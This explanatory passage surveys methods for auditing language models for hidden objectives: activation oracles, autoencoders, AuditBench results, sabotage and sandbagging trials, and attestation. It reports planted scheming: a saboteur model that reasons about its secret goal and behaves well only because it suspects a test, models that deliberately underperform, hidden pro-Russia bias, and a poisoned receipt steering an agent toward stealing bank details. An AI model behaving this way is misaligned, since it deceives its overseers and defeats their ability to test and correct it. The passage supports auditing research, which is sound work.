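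Researchers can also train a model to answer direct questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that these oracles beat other interpretability methods at extracting secrets from test models. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how further training can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts, so finding nothing may reflect a fault in the oracle rather than the absence of a planted objective.

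### From a representation to an aim

A successful probe shows that an activation contains information correlated with the label, but not that the model uses that information. Researchers test whether the model uses it by changing the activation and observing the output. Šekrst and Geld recount an example in which Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento".

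Natural language autoencoders don't include such a test in their training. Šekrst and Geld argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. A shelf number identifies a library book without describing its contents, and a sentence could likewise identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. In separate interventions, though, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and converted the edit into a change in the activation. The model produced the new rhyme about half the time.

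A representation can influence what a model does without being an aim. Suppose an investigator finds a feature that represents stealing bank details and is active when the agent opens `bank-login.txt`. The feature would probably be active in an agent that aimed to steal them, but it might also be active in one that was obeying a poisoned receipt or had noticed that the receipt was a trick. If suppressing the feature makes the agent leave the file alone, the feature contributed to the action, but suppressing it might also stop an agent that was only obeying the receipt. To establish an aim, the investigator would have to show that the same feature steers the agent in many situations, including some with no poisoned receipt.

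The readings "reward" and "bias" are persuasive partly because the researchers already knew they had trained the model to please reward models. An investigator who didn't know a model's objective would have to pick out the relevant words from everything else the lens produces.

### Audits of many models

A single test model can't show how well a method works in general. In 2025 an Anthropic auditing agent found seven of ten planted behaviours (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*). For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or trying to make users emotionally attached. They planted the behaviour in each model using either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, then trained the model in one of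 two ways not to confess.

An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. For the first three tools in the table, another model generated varied prompts.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Model continues raw text | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
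| Model continues an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
| No added tool | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Methods that do use them helped with some targets. With features from a sparse autoencoder, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. But the agent found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs by having the model continue raw text.

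The honesty tool did worst partly because models with altered activations often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. A confession is therefore weak evidence, even when an auditor gets it by manipulating the model's internals. The scores don't reflect such mistakes, since an agent that makes nine false accusations and one true one gets full marks.

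Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the 2025 model with the harder task of finding the single objective behind its many odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditing agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs when they had the paper's method, and in less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for separate habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

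This is a real improvement, though the agents still failed about six times out of seven. They also had help, because the researchers applied the method at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown objective wouldn't know which layer to choose.

### Innocent models

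To measure false alarms, auditors need some models with nothing planted in them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed two benign models with three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher had two hours to judge all five models.

The researcher classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging the scores hid it.

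*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a trial with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. In 40 hours of work, the auditors identified one of the two, found the other "suspicious but not conclusive", and cleared the three models that had not deliberately underperformed.

We can't infer much about the false positive rate from either result. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all innocent models would still clear both of two innocent models 25% of the time, and all three of three 12.5% of the time, if its errors were independent. The saboteurs were also easy to detect, since Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained them to hide what they were doing.

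### Objectives that nobody planted

An aim that arises in ordinary training may look quite different from a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planting method changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that developed more diffusely. Their results also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted, and nobody knows which group of models a naturally misaligned one would resemble. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which was trained on documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on conversations and then trained more strongly against confessing.

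The training that plants an objective can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined published test models and found that some had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation. They retrained 80 of them with a gentler method. In the models whose general abilities recovered most, an older relative of the Jacobian lens also became better at revealing the planted rule. This is a correlation, but it means that when a tool fails on a damaged test model, the damage may be the cause.

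Many of AuditBench's targets are also habits rather than aims. For example, one of the 14 behaviours is growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and an auditor can discover this without learning what purpose, if any, it serves. The 2025 model is still a better test of whether auditors can find an aim, because they had to explain why it did so many unrelated things.

### When the model recognises the test

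All these audits depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. One of the saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment shows how this assumption can fail. An employee in a simulated scenario ordered it to release another AI model without authorisation. In its reasoning, the saboteur wrote that "my actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". It then considered whether the situation was a test, in which case refusing might earn it trust and more freedom later. It refused, so an auditor who saw only its actions would have recorded good behaviour.

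Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that recognition of tests had risen from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. To estimate the effect on an audit, let $p$ be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it takes a situation for real, and $q$ the share of tests it recognises. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises tests at random, the audit measures

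$$(1-q)\,p.$$

If recognition were random, its rise from 2% to 20.6% would lower the measured rate for $p = 10\%$ from 9.8% to 7.9%, which an auditor could tolerate. But recognition is unlikely to be random. Scenarios that offer a tempting chance to do harm may be the ones that look artificial, and if the model recognises all of them, the audit will measure a rate of zero.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested also doesn't always appear in its output. In a test of whether Claude destroys files while coding, Anthropic's new method found signs that Claude recognized the test in 16% of cases, though Claude never wrote that it suspected one. The figure was 26% for a popular coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary use of Claude. These percentages are rough, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript if any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens produced a matching description.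 The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, but both were conversations about designing tests, so the model was representing that topic and probably not a belief that it was being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by rewriting test prompts to be more realistic, and the signs of recognition tended to decrease. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same decrease would appear if the model represented only how artificial a prompt looks and had formed no belief about being tested. For an auditor, it may matter more whether the representation changes what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues found cases in which the lens showed "fake" or "fictional" during a test, and removing those representations made the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. That is strong evidence that good behaviour in a test can depend on recognising the test,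 although a model that can no longer represent fiction may also misunderstand the scenario in other ways.

Developers have begun to acknowledge this limit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that its automated audits don't establish what the model would do in real use, partly because the model may recognise the scenarios as artificial. A user who leaves a decoy password file in `Receipts` to see whether the agent opens it has the same problem, because the agent may recognise the file as a decoy.

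### What a user can check

Like the fourth team in 2025, someone whose agent runs on a cloud model can send messages but cannot examine the model's weights, activations or training data. In AuditBench, ordinary chat was enough to find the planted objective in about a third of runs, but the auditing agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses.

A user who runs an open model on their own hardware can examine its activations. Probes take little compute to train once somebody has labelled the examples. Training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 data-centre processors. Few people will do that at home, but Anthropic has published trained autoencoders for several open models.

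Cloud users could rely on someone else's audit if they knew that the audited model was the one answering them. *Remote attestation* can provide this kind of evidence by letting a computer prove to a distant device which software it is running. Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac.

1. As the server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads.
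2. A protected chip signs the hash with a secret key. The manufacturer has vouched for the matching public key.
3. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the hash in a public log of approved software.
4. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the request so that only that server can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Apple Intelligence Private Cloud Compute PCC initial threat modeling* confirms that Apple devices communicate only with PCC servers whose software is in the public log. Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production build so that outsiders can inspect the software that the hashes identify (quoted in Willison, 2024). Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for this inspection. For a user worried about where the receipts go, this is much better than a privacy policy. Mortensen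 (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, describes it as a technical limit on what a remote service can do with the user's data.

The user still has to trust whoever made the chip and holds its keys. In Apple's original design, that is Apple. A question on Apple's developer forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, cites reports that PCC now also runs on Nvidia hardware in Google's data centres, and asks whether the same guarantees hold there. If the reports are right, users would have to trust more than one manufacturer.

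Attestation identifies software but doesn't show what its objectives are. If the hash covers the model's weights, it can show that a company hasn't secretly replaced the model that auditors examined. But a model with a hidden objective has a hash as valid as any other, so Anthropic's model that favors chocolate recipes would pass every check on the list once someone had entered it in the log. Attestation of the server also doesn't cover the harness on the user's laptop, which carries out the model's actions.
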